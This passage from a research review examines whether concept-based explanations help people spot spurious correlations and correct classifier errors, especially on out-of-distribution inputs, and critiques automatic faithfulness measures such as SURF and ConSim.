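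With Yeh and colleagues' method, accuracy rose slightly while confidence fell, from 4.52 to 4.22 on the beer reviews and from 4.44 to 3.80 on the news articles. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that confusing explanations reduce trust. Lower confidence would be good if it fell more when the model was wrong, but we can't tell from the averages whether it did.

All the texts came from the datasets that the classifiers were built for, and the researchers chose samples on which each method was 80% to 90% accurate. In a separate check without participants, they misspelled or replaced 5% of the words in 100 texts from each dataset. The ranking of the three most important concepts hardly changed, with correlations of about 0.90 to 0.95 (0.80 to 0.87 for the top five). This suggests that users would see similar explanations for slightly noisy texts. But the altered texts were still familiar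 kinds of text, such as beer reviews, and a concept can keep its rank even if it is responding to the wrong words.

### Finding what a model wrongly relies on

A model can rely on the wrong feature and still be easy to predict on familiar inputs, because there the wrong feature usually occurs together with the right one. The two are less likely to occur together on unfamiliar inputs. If explanations helped people find such wrong features, people could anticipate some of the model's failures before seeing any. Two studies from 2022 tested this.

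Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, invented two animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which are made of blocks and differ in the position of their legs. They also made the colour and shape of the blocks partly predictive of the animal, and trained a classifier that reached 96.7% accuracy. Because they could change one attribute at a time, they knew what the classifier relied on. Changing the legs' position reversed 41.7% of its predictions, changing the colour 7.1%, and changing the shape 3.9%. Changing the background reversed 2.6%, but in no consistent direction.

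In the main study, 240 participants judged which attributes mattered to the classifier. Each participant saw one of three displays:

- a plain grid of 50 images, sorted into columns by how certain the classifier was
- counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered to push the prediction one way or the other
- five automatically discovered concepts, illustrated by example images with the relevant regions highlighted

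The researchers designed the grid as a simple but strong baseline. In a preliminary study, 50 people struggled to find both biases with it, which left room for a more elaborate explanation to do better. But concepts helped people less than the grid did, while counterfactuals helped about as much overall and more for some attributes.

The dataset was designed to be difficult for this kind of explanation. Colour and shape occupy the same part of the image, so highlighting the body doesn't show which of them matters. The five concepts were also only weakly correlated with the classifier's output (0.21 to 0.34). A better concept method might well have beaten the grid. But the collie chart could have a similar problem, because a patch that illustrates "furry dog skin" shows colour, texture and lighting together.

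The images in this study came from the same generator as the training data, so they were new to the participants but in-distribution for the classifier. Sixt and colleagues argue that any explanation should be compared with a baseline of looking at inputs and outputs. For an OOD detector, the equivalent baseline would be a grid of accepted "collies" next to a grid of flagged ones. These grids are easy to produce, but Choi and colleagues' chart has not yet been compared with them.

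Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether people notice a flaw they haven't been told about. They trained classifiers on images in which one class carried an artificial signal, such as a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as reliant on the signal if adding it to images of other classes changed the prediction to the marked class more than 85% of the time.

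The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned one of two randomly assigned groups about possible signals. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: a map of influential pixels, a ranking of influential training images, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept chosen by the user. Only the concept scores were effective, and only when participants had been warned and the signal was visible in the image, which a subtle blur was not.

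The second result favours concepts, but a user of TCAV has to think of "hospital tag" before the method can show that the model relies on one. Choi and colleagues' search could in principle find the tag without that suggestion. The concept would still have to rank among the top five, and the user would have to recognise the tag in the example patches and realise that it shouldn't affect the decision.

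Participants may also have noticed more than their ratings show. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. So in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, a low rating would be good evidence that a participant spotted the flaw, but a high rating is weaker evidence that they missed it.

The artificial signals were part of the training data, so an OOD detector is not especially likely to flag an image for containing one. Only the combination of signal and breed would be unfamiliar, such as a tag on a breed that never carried one in training. Adebayo and colleagues' results are therefore mostly relevant to images that a detector wrongly accepts.

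Later work has qualified their conclusion but has not settled the question. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score how well any type of explanation reveals a spurious correlation that is not known beforehand, and argues that some explanations may be effective. A good score would show that an explanation contains the information, but not that a person would notice it. VisionLogic's husky result is better evidence about people, because it shows that participants can learn to predict a biased model from its concepts. However, participants did not have to object to the bias, and someone can correctly predict that the model will answer "wolf" whenever there is snow without concluding that anything is wrong.

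### What people like in an explanation

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether people do object. They showed 59 participants photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, along with an AI's verdict on whether each situation was dangerous. To explain each verdict, they showed five other photographs that the AI supposedly treated as similar. Because the AI was simulated, the researchers could control exactly what these photographs had in common.

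The AI appears to use distance if all five images show someone equally close to the tracks, and the background if they all share one. The background is irrelevant to the danger here, and relying on it would make the AI unreliable in other places. An instruction video warned participants that too much similarity raises doubts about whether an AI can handle other images.

Participants rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100. The table shows the average rating when the five photographs kept a feature of the original and when they varied it.

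| Feature | Kept | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person is doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The first three differences were significant and make sense, because those features affect the danger. The background ratings should have differed in the opposite direction, but there was no significant difference (p = 0.10). Forty of the 59 participants rated the two conditions less than five points apart, 14 preferred the repeated background, and only five preferred the varied one, so the result was not due to opposite opinions cancelling out.

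When the photographs varied in distance, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same (p = 0.01). They rated the AI higher for using an irrelevant feature when it had apparently failed to use the most important one. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have answered an easier question than the one they were asked, judging whether the features mattered to them instead of how the AI used those features. An earlier study by Müller had broadly similar results. Participants preferred example images that closely matched the original, and did not distinguish between an AI that generalised sensibly and one that made systematic mistakes.

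The participants were novices, and they rated the AI's performance without being asked to look for a flaw. They might have given better answers if asked directly about the background. But the same background appeared in all five photographs, which made it much easier to spot than the patterns a real model might pick up, such as a preference for rural scenes or sunny weather.

The study did not use a real model, so there was no training distribution that an image could fall inside or outside. It is still relevant to unfamiliar inputs, because relying on the background makes a classifier fail in a new place, and participants had evidence of this reliance before any failure occurred.

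The collie chart can lead readers to a similar mistake because it shows a match with the ID profile as a good sign, even when the matching concept is part of the background, such as the sea around a dolphin.

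## Experiments on decisions made with a model's help

In the experiments below, participants answered a question after seeing a model's suggestion, and the researchers compared their answers with the truth. Participants had to act on the model's output, which people don't have to do when they only rate an explanation or use it to predict that output. For unfamiliar inputs, the cases where the model was wrong matter most.

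### Sparrows that participants did not know

Bogani and colleagues ran two studies. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, a task most adults have practised. In the other, 342 people classified sparrows as Le Conte's or Savannah after seeing three example photographs of each.

Each model was a CBM with six concepts, three supporting each answer. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird concepts included "white throat" and "striped chest". Six is far below the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend, so the lists were not too long.

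The researchers divided participants into four groups. The first had no help, and the second saw only the model's label. The third also saw the six concepts as boxes, which were blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if not. The fourth could also intervene by clicking the boxes. Everyone classified ten items without feedback. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on exactly eight.

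| Help | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The paper does not report the three figures marked "about". They are calculated from the other columns, given that each participant saw eight items of one kind and two of the other. Rounding could change them by four or five points.

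For emails, every kind of help was better than none, but the three kinds did not differ significantly from one another. For sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than the group without help, while the label-only group did not. However, neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group (p = 1 and p = 0.64), so the averages don't show that concepts added anything to the label.

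### When the model was wrong

The most encouraging result comes from the email study. On emails that the model misclassified, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). There were only two possible answers, so every wrong answer matched the model's. Participants therefore agreed with the model's mistakes 32% of the time with concepts and 45% with the label alone.

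This is the kind of help a person needs on an unfamiliar input, but the evidence for it is weak. The pool contained only six misclassified emails, and each participant saw two of them. Participants with editable concepts saw the same boxes, but their advantage over the label-only group was smaller and not significant. Those with fixed concepts did no better on these emails than people who had no help. The concepts may have protected participants from a misleading label without helping them notice anything they would otherwise have missed.

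For sparrows, concepts did not protect people from the model's mistakes. All the significant gains came from photographs the model classified correctly. On photographs it misclassified, people without help seem to have done best, though their lead over the fixed-concept group was not quite significant (p = 0.058).

A likely reason for the contrast is that participants could judge the emails for themselves. If a model classifies a message as legitimate because it asks for a reply, a person who has seen similar scams can object. Someone who has just learned what a Savannah sparrow looks like has little basis for questioning the model's answer, and a list of plausible features may make a wrong answer more convincing. However, the two studies differed in other ways, and only four photographs in the sparrow pool were misclassified.

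A simple calculation suggests what this could mean for unfamiliar inputs. Let e be the share of sparrows that the model gets wrong, and suppose people behave as they did in the study. Their accuracy in per cent is then

without help: 74(1 − e) + 69e = 74 − 5e

with fixed concepts: 90(1 − e) + 50e = 90 − 40e

At the study's error rate of 20%, concepts add nine points. The two lines cross at e = 16/35, or about 46%, and at higher error rates people would do better without the model. This figure is uncertain because it depends on the estimates in the last column. People might also rely less on a model that was plainly failing, although participants who receive no feedback may not find out that it is.

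### How familiar the sparrows were to the model

The sparrow photographs may not have been familiar inputs for the model, even though they came from the test set of a standard dataset. Bogani and colleagues trained the part that detects concepts on photographs of the other 198 species, leaving out both sparrows. Only the part that turns concepts into a species used the two sparrows, and it learned from their annotated concepts instead of those the detector found in the photographs.

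The concept detector therefore had to recognise a white throat on two bird species it had not been trained on. This is a mild change, since it had seen many other birds and worked from the output of a large pretrained image network. Even so, on the 59 test photographs of the two species, only 60% of the concepts it reported were present according to the annotations, and it missed a third of the concepts that were present. The paper gives no matching figures for species in the training set, so it is unclear how many of these errors were due to the new species.

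Concept errors may also have made people reject correct answers. In an exploratory analysis, participants with fixed concepts became less likely to follow a correct label as the number of wrongly detected concepts rose. Each extra error multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.72. Participants who could edit the concepts showed no decline, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042). But neither group's trend was significant by itself, and no photograph had more than two errors.

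If the pattern is real, its value depends on whether the input is familiar. Wrong concepts are a good reason to doubt the model's label when the label is also wrong, which is more common on unfamiliar inputs. On familiar inputs, wrong concepts may lead people to reject a correct label.

### What people did when they could correct the model

Participants were more likely to edit concepts that the model had detected wrongly than those it had detected correctly. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. With emails, where it is harder to say whether a concept is present, they changed 22% and 9%.

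Participants still left most errors in place. This mattered for the sparrows because the part of the model that turns concepts into a species classified all 59 test photographs correctly when given the annotated concepts. The model's mistakes on those photographs therefore came from misread features, and correcting every feature would have shown participants the right species each time. Participants with editable concepts were right on only 60% of the photographs that the model had misclassified. Human corrections were much worse than the perfect ones that a program supplied in Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' tests.

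The labels on the boxes may have contributed. Bogani and colleagues reworded some of the dataset's labels to make them easier to understand, and in at least one case the new label described a different feature. The model had learned to detect a "brown crown", but participants read "crested head", which the instructions defined as a small tuft of raised feathers. A participant who correctly saw no tuft and switched the box off would have switched off the model's "brown crown" feature, marking the bird's crown as not brown.

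About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did so (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows). When the researchers excluded them, average accuracy on the sparrows rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). Even then, the advantage was significant only on photographs the model had classified correctly. On photographs it had misclassified, the participants who had edited concepts scored 65%, and the difference from the label-only group could easily have been due to chance.

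Self-selection also weakens the comparison, because the people who chose to edit may have been more motivated from the start. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because leaving out the non-editors made no comparable difference with emails. That argument is not conclusive, since extra effort may help more when the task is to inspect a photograph closely.

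Leaving out the non-editors may have biased the comparison with the label-only group. The published averages were 83% for all 86 participants and 86% for the 56 editors, which means the 30 non-editors averaged about 77%. They had seen the same boxes as the fixed-concept group, which averaged 82%, so they were probably less careful or less able than most participants. The label-only group presumably contained similar people, but nobody could identify them and leave them out.

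Comparing individual answers has a related weakness, because people may edit concepts most readily when they already know the answer. Participants classified 88% of sparrows correctly when they had edited at least one concept, and 79% when they had not. The analysis accounted for differences between people and between photographs, but not for how sure participants felt about each bird.

The fairest estimate comes from analyzing everyone in the group to which they were assigned. On that basis, editable concepts gave 83% for both tasks, and fixed concepts gave 83% for emails and 82% for sparrows. Being able to edit the concepts made no measurable difference on average.

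The exclusions in the sparrow study may hide some of the benefit of help. The researchers excluded 209 of 551 recruits, nearly all for failing an attention check. Of the 196 who failed, 130 were in the group without help and only nine were in the group with editable concepts. If the people who failed were also worse at the task, those left in the unaided group were unusually attentive. The researchers suggest instead that people without an AI system had less text to read on the screen and overlooked the instructions hidden in it.

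### Cards that the model did not know

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied a change that affects the model but not the person. They asked 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play 15 games of Blackjack, in which a player tries to beat the dealer's total without going over 21. From the second game onwards, a CBM looked at an image of the cards and suggested a move. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card.

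The model had two versions. One was trained on a single style of playing card and chose the best move for 98.9% of test images. The other was trained on cards whose aces and sevens were drawn in a different style, to make it less accurate on standard cards. The researchers give its accuracy as 81.3%. The paper implies, but doesn't quite state, that participants then played with standard cards.

This resembles the situation of a person looking at an out-of-distribution input. The player recognizes an ace whatever its style, but the model may misread it. The concepts are also unusually easy to check. If the model reports a total of 12 for a ten and a seven, anyone can see the mistake.

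The table gives the percentage of moves that matched a standard strategy guide. For each group that could edit concepts, it shows separate results for people who did and people who did not.

| What participants saw | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, never edited | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Editable concepts, edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |
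| Editable concepts and pixel maps, never edited | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Editable concepts and pixel maps, edited | 83.4% | 86.6% |

With the less accurate model, concepts raised people's accuracy by 3.3 points. Each of the eight groups had about 13 members, and if the margins in the paper are standard errors, the standard error of this difference is about 3.6 points. The result is compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit, or some harm. Across both models, the improvement was significant (p = 0.042), but only in a one-sided test, which doesn't check whether concepts made people less accurate. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. The gain was also larger with the more accurate model, for which the cards were familiar.

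The paper's summary rows are unsuitable for comparing the two models. The rows for all users of each model repeat the figures and margins for the groups that saw no explanation. The version that Furby and colleagues published in 2026 has the same repetition.

Concepts also made participants agree more often with the less accurate model, on 73.9% of moves instead of 70.4%. Accuracy rose by a similar amount, which is reassuring, but the paper doesn't separate agreement with good suggestions from agreement with bad ones. It also doesn't separate hands with an ace or a seven from the rest. About 40% of opening deals from a fresh deck include at least one of these cards among the three the player can see. The averages therefore mix unfamiliar inputs with a larger number of familiar ones, and could hide any benefit on the unfamiliar hands.

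People who edited the less accurate model's concepts did better than those who could have but didn't, by 8.6 points without pixel maps and about 3 points with them. This is encouraging, since editing should matter most when the model misreads the cards. Participants kept correcting wrong concepts throughout the session but gradually stopped changing correct ones.

However, the numbers are very small. Of the 52 participants who could edit concepts, 23 did, and the paper's counts imply that they did so on only 60 moves. Across both models, editors were not significantly more accurate than those who could have edited but didn't (p = 0.195). Self-selection could also affect this comparison, because good players are more likely to notice a wrong total.

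Furby and colleagues treat agreement with the model as a sign of trust and report that editing increased it, with agreement at 86.7% for moves with edits and 77.1% for moves without. Part of this increase comes from counting participants as agreeing if their move matched any of the model's suggestions, before or after an edit. Someone who adjusted the concepts until the model suggested "stand", and then stood, counted as agreeing. For moves with edits, agreement before any edits was 76.7%, almost the same as for moves without edits.

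The researchers classed 160 of the 243 edits as adjustments rather than straightforward corrections. Adjustments include changing a concept repeatedly or moving it to an intermediate value. This helps explain why editing often made the concept values more accurate without improving the model's suggestions. The researchers suspect that the model weighs concepts differently from people. Some participants may also have been experimenting to see how the model would respond, which could help them in later games but would not improve the current suggestion.

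Bogani and colleagues criticise the design for its small groups and its unusual interface, in which participants moved a slider to change concepts that can only be true or false. They also point out that the study had no group without help. All participants played their first game without help, scoring 74.4%, so practice could account for some of the later improvement.

### Skin images and expert users

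Furby and colleagues also tested 12 consultant and trainee doctors with expertise in dermatology. Each doctor classified ten images as either melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model described each image with 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". It was right on 70% of these images, well below its 88% on the full test set.

The experts were right 78.3% of the time, more often than the model, but the experiment can't show whether concepts had anything to do with this. Both groups saw concepts and could edit them, and the only difference was that one group also saw pixel maps. No group worked alone or saw only the label, so the experts' own skill could explain the whole result.

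The group with pixel maps scored 81.7% and the other group scored 75.0%. With only six people per group, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The experts also lacked the patient history and additional photographs they would normally have in a clinic.

The researchers also infer that experts who did not edit the model's concepts trusted it too much. Experts agreed with the model 81.8% of the time on images where they edited no concepts, and with its first answer 65.6% of the time on images where they did edit. But these percentages come from 88 answers without edits and 32 with them, so they compare different images as well as different people. A dermatologist who disagrees with the model's first answer has more reason to change its concepts, so the disagreement may have caused the editing rather than the reverse.

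The images came from the same collection as the training data, and the participants were familiar with the diseases, so the study provides little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. Its main value is that the participants were experts doing a realistic task.

### Unfamiliar cases with other kinds of explanation

Liu and colleagues designed their experiments around out-of-distribution inputs, which neither of the concept studies did. Their explanations used the model's input features rather than concepts it had detected. Two tasks used records of criminal defendants. The model predicted whether defendants in the ICPSR dataset would break the terms of their pretrial release, and whether those in the COMPAS dataset would reoffend within two years. A third task was to identify which of five professions a person had from a short online biography.

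To create unfamiliar cases, the researchers trained each model on only part of the data. The training data for the defendant models included nobody younger than 25 or 26, and the training data for the biography model included no text shorter than 281 characters. They chose these cutoffs to make the model's accuracy fall as far as possible on the unfamiliar cases. That makes an effect on people easier to find, but the drop in accuracy may be larger than in ordinary use.

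Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited online and divided into six groups. After a short training phase, they judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Depending on the group, they had no help, explanations only during training, or explanations in both phases. Static explanations coloured the features by their effect on the prediction. Interactive ones also let participants change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. Changing the inputs this way resembles editing the concepts of a CBM.

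The table compares people who had no help with the models working alone.

| Task | Familiar cases: people | Familiar cases: model | Unfamiliar cases: people | Unfamiliar cases: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants (ICPSR) | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Defendants (COMPAS) | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Biographies | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The participants' own accuracy fell by about five percentage points on younger defendants, who were outside the range of the model's training data. This left them close to the 50% that guessing would achieve. A young defendant's future behaviour is hard to predict, even when the defendant seems ordinary. With biographies, people did better on the unfamiliar cases, but the model was still more accurate.

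On familiar cases, people helped by the model did significantly worse than the model alone in every task. On unfamiliar cases, they never did significantly better than the model, whichever explanation they saw. They roughly matched it when judging defendants and did worse when judging biographies. The gap between people and the model was smaller than on familiar cases in almost every group, which Liu and colleagues consider a sign that people have more to contribute on unfamiliar cases. But the gap also shrinks if the model gets worse while people's performance stays the same.

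Data on agreement help separate these possibilities. For defendants, participants agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. This is an improvement, but the explanations may not have caused it. Half of the groups saw no predictions while making their decisions, so their "agreement" meant only that they happened to give the same answer as the model. For biographies, by contrast, participants agreed with the model more overall on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones.

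Participants felt that interactive explanations were useful, but the explanations did not consistently improve accuracy. In the defendant tasks, people who used them were more likely to focus on age and race when asked which features mattered. They were also less likely to identify the most important features, and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. Liu and colleagues suggest that interaction may have reinforced existing biases.

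Their pilot interviews with 15 people show how this could happen. Participants tended to reject a prediction when its explanation clashed with their intuition. One asked why the model treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would comply with the terms of release, when they expected the opposite. The researchers suggest that people facing serious consequences may behave more cautiously, but the explanation gave the participant no way to check whether the model was right.

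### How far these results apply to concepts

Prior arrests and age are readable features, much like concepts, and Liu and colleagues' models computed their answers directly from them. In that respect, their explanations resemble the second half of a CBM, which bases its answer on a short list of named values. People who could explore such a list still judged unfamiliar cases no better, so one should be cautious about concept explanations too.

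A defendant's age in Liu and colleagues' experiments was a fact in a record, while "white throat" is the model's interpretation of a photograph. On an unfamiliar image, that interpretation may be wrong, which adds a source of error that those experiments didn't have. But the person can check the interpretation by looking at the throat, which gives them an extra chance to notice the model's mistake. Participants reading a defendant's record had nothing comparable to check.

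The explanations in these experiments also did not show what was unusual about the unfamiliar cases. A participant saw that a defendant was 19 and how age affected the prediction, but not that everyone in the training data was at least 25. A comparison like Choi and colleagues' ID profile would add this information. People might then make better use of a warning than they did of the coloured features. The experiments did not test this, because no group received such a comparison.

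An earlier experiment, which Furby and colleagues summarise, does combine concepts with a change in the data. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) asked people to repair a model after the relationships between concepts had shifted, for instance when two concepts no longer appeared together. Removing the concepts that participants chose worked better than removing concepts at random, and almost as well as further training. People can therefore use concepts to identify what a model should ignore in a new setting. However, this is a developer's task, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether to accept the model's answer for a single image.

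### What a direct test would have to compare

None of these experiments explained a language model's answer or showed participants a detector's flag, so none tested whether a concept explanation makes a flag more or less believable. Bogani and colleagues found that, even for ordinary classification, most user studies of concepts did not measure how well people and models perform together. They name two exceptions, the work of Furby and colleagues and a study by Das, Chernova and Kim (2023). The latter gave people concept explanations while they practised a game and then tested them without help. The explanations improved their play, but as training rather than as support during a decision.

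Bogani and colleagues' design would need few changes to work with a detector. One group would see the label, another the label and the flag, and a third the label, the flag and the concept chart. Since only the chart would differ between the second and third groups, comparing their decisions would measure what the explanation adds. Choi and colleagues' reason for not running a study would not apply, because participants would only have to accept or reject a label.

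The sample of difficult cases would need to be larger. In the sparrow study, each group had 85 people, and each person saw two cases the model got wrong, which gives about 170 answers per group. If accuracy is near 60%, the true difference between two groups would have to be at least about 15 percentage points for an 80% chance of a significant result. With five errors per person, about 9 points would be enough. Both figures are optimistic because they treat answers from the same person as independent.

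The test would also need false alarms, in which the detector flags an ordinary image with a correct label. If every flag were justified, a chart that only made people more likely to follow the flags would appear to improve their judgement. Researchers could test whether the concepts help people tell justified flags from mistaken ones only if the experiment included both.

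## Automatic scores compared with human performance

Testing every new version of an explanation method on people would be slow and expensive, so developers usually compare methods by automatic scores such as detection completeness and concept separability. These scores are a good substitute only if explanations with better scores also help people more. Researchers can check this by scoring a set of explanations and then testing the same explanations on people.

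### Early comparisons with people

The first checks of this kind mostly concerned attribution methods, which highlight influential pixels. The usual proxy was faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what the model relies on. A common faithfulness test, the deletion test, removes the pixels the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's score for the predicted class falls.

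Colin and colleagues ran this test on six attribution methods in three scenarios: distinguishing huskies from wolves, one family of leaves from another, and kit foxes from red foxes. They compared the faithfulness scores with how much each method had improved people's predictions of the model's decisions. Some methods helped in the husky and leaf scenarios, but the least useful methods in those scenarios were among the most faithful. Two other faithfulness measures predicted usefulness no better. The paper shows these relationships in charts without giving correlation coefficients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the correlation as negative for huskies and leaves, with no consistent pattern across all three scenarios.

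With only six methods, a correlation within one scenario would have to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

The human results suggest a more basic problem with proxies that give each method one score for all tasks. Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, had the highest utility score for huskies (1.34) and the lowest for foxes (0.90). Across the six methods, the published utility scores for these two scenarios correlate at about −0.83. The differences between methods for foxes were not significant, so the exact correlation means little, but such a proxy could not have predicted both sets of results.

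A measure that took the task into account did better. Colin and colleagues cut out the regions that each method highlighted and used a program to estimate how similar they looked in the two classes. A highlighted region should help less if it looks much the same in both classes, as the ears of two kinds of fox may. Across all 18 combinations of method and scenario, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.75 between this similarity and utility. Much of that correlation comes from differences between the three scenarios, and the researchers looked for an explanation only after seeing which scenario the methods had failed in, so the measure needs testing on new tasks.

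Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, compared automatic scores with how well 320 lay people and 11 machine-learning researchers could judge whether a classifier's labels were correct. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence. Most groups also saw either a map of important pixels or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The images came from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and from a set of 120 dog breeds.

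The proxies measured whether a map highlighted the object that the label named. In the "pointing game", one of the proxies, a map passes if its brightest point falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the three proxies had correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 with people's accuracy. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for a second attribution method on both collections, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. The highest correlation, 0.22, accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

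These figures probably understate the true relationship. Only about two people saw each combination of image and explanation, so the accuracy for a single image was often 0%, 50% or 100%, largely by chance. If real differences between images made up 30% of the variation in accuracy, an observed correlation of 0.22 would mean a true correlation of about 0.40.

The researchers calculated the correlations only on ordinary photographs that the model had classified correctly, which is a more serious limitation for unfamiliar inputs. The right answer was always to accept the label, so a person who accepted everything would have scored 100%. The comparison therefore covers only one half of appropriate reliance, following correct advice, and could not have shown whether a better map helps people reject a wrong label. The proxies would also be hard to apply to wrong labels, because the boxes mark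 the object that is actually in the image.

### Faithfulness scores for concept explanations

Faithfulness measures made for concept explanations use a surrogate, a calculation meant to reproduce the model's output from the explanation alone. If the surrogate's output is close to the model's, the explanation counts as faithful. The score therefore depends on how much the surrogate itself contributes to reproducing the output.

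Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that existing measures allow the surrogate to be too complex. A method can show the user a few concepts with importance weights, but earn a high score with a surrogate that feeds the concept scores through a trained neural network. The user cannot carry out the calculation behind that score. In Kumar and Ahuja's experiments, the surrogate from Yeh and colleagues' completeness measure had about a million trained parameters. Detection completeness also relies on a trained network and has the same weakness.

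Kumar and Ahuja also reject deletion tests for concepts. Setting a concept's score to zero may not remove the concept cleanly, and it can create an internal representation that no real image would produce. The model's response then shows how it behaves on an artificial kind of unfamiliar input, which may not reveal what it relied on for the original image.

Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses only the quantities in the explanation. For each class, it multiplies each concept score by that concept's weight and adds up the results:

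estimated class score = weight₁ × concept score₁ + weight₂ × concept score₂ + …

If "furry dog skin" scores 0.8 with a weight of 3 and "oval dog face" scores 0.5 with a weight of 2, the estimate for "collie" is 3.4. SURF then compares these estimates with the model's raw class scores, and also converts both into probabilities and compares those:

probability error = ½ Σ |model's probability − surrogate's probability|

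The sum covers all classes, so the error can be above zero even when the model and the surrogate have the same top class. For example, if the model gives 90% to "collie" and 10% to "wolf", while the surrogate gives 60% and 40%, the error is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

To test the measures themselves, Kumar and Ahuja created three explanations whose order of quality they knew in advance. The best was the classifier's own final layer, rewritten as concepts and weights. The second had randomised weights, and the third had randomised weights and concepts. The table gives the average probability error that each surrogate produced on a classifier of 101 kinds of object, where 0 is perfect.

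| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random weights | Random concepts and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

The surrogate from ICE, an earlier concept method, ignores the weights, so randomising them changed nothing. With Yeh and colleagues' surrogate, random concepts did much better than perfect ones. A likely reason is that random directions preserve a good deal of the information in a representation, and a trained network can learn to recover it. (A second version of the same surrogate, trained with a different objective, did badly on all three explanations.)

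This result suggests a simple check on Choi and colleagues' explanations: calculating detection completeness for 100 random concept vectors. If those also scored around 0.94, a high score would reveal little about the concepts a user sees. SURF could not replace detection completeness without further work, because it applies only to concepts at a classifier's last layer.

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods for discovering concepts, with five concepts per class. CDISCO, ICE and CRAFT break a table of numbers into simpler parts. MCD and HU-MCD represent each concept by a group of directions instead of one.

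| Method | Average error in raw class scores | Probability error | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| Yeh and colleagues | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. On a second task, estimating a person's age from a photograph, the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the model's estimate by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. Adding more concepts steadily improved only MCD and HU-MCD, and their gains levelled off.

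One proposed cause that matters for unfamiliar inputs is that five of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class. Even an ordinary picture of something else is therefore out-of-distribution for those concepts, and a street scene labelled "collie" would presumably be even more so.

An explanation may not mislead people even if the error in its predicted probabilities is high. With random weights, SURF's surrogate still picked the model's top class 97.5% of the time, although its error was almost as high as with random concepts. Such an explanation might be enough for someone who only wants to know which label the model chose, but it might not help someone trying to understand an OOD flag, because detectors such as Energy use the raw scores of every class.

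Kumar and Ahuja did not compare SURF with human performance. The little indirect evidence is consistent with the two agreeing, since CRAFT scores poorly on SURF and was never significantly better than no explanation in Geng and colleagues' experiments. But one method is not enough to validate a measure, and the two studies used different classifiers and displays. SURF's weighted sum is also only a guess at how people reason, since they may look at the longest bar and ignore the rest.

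### Language models in place of people

Another kind of proxy imitates the human experiment instead of measuring a property of the explanation. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used large language models to do the task that people do in a simulatability study. The model being explained was a text classifier, such as one that reads a short biography and predicts the person's occupation.

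The test has three phases:

- The simulated user receives a description of the task and, depending on the condition, a list of the concepts that matter for each class. A concept appears as the five words that activate it most strongly, such as "surgery", "operation" and "scalpel".
- It then studies example texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts that mattered for each text. Some conditions leave this phase out.
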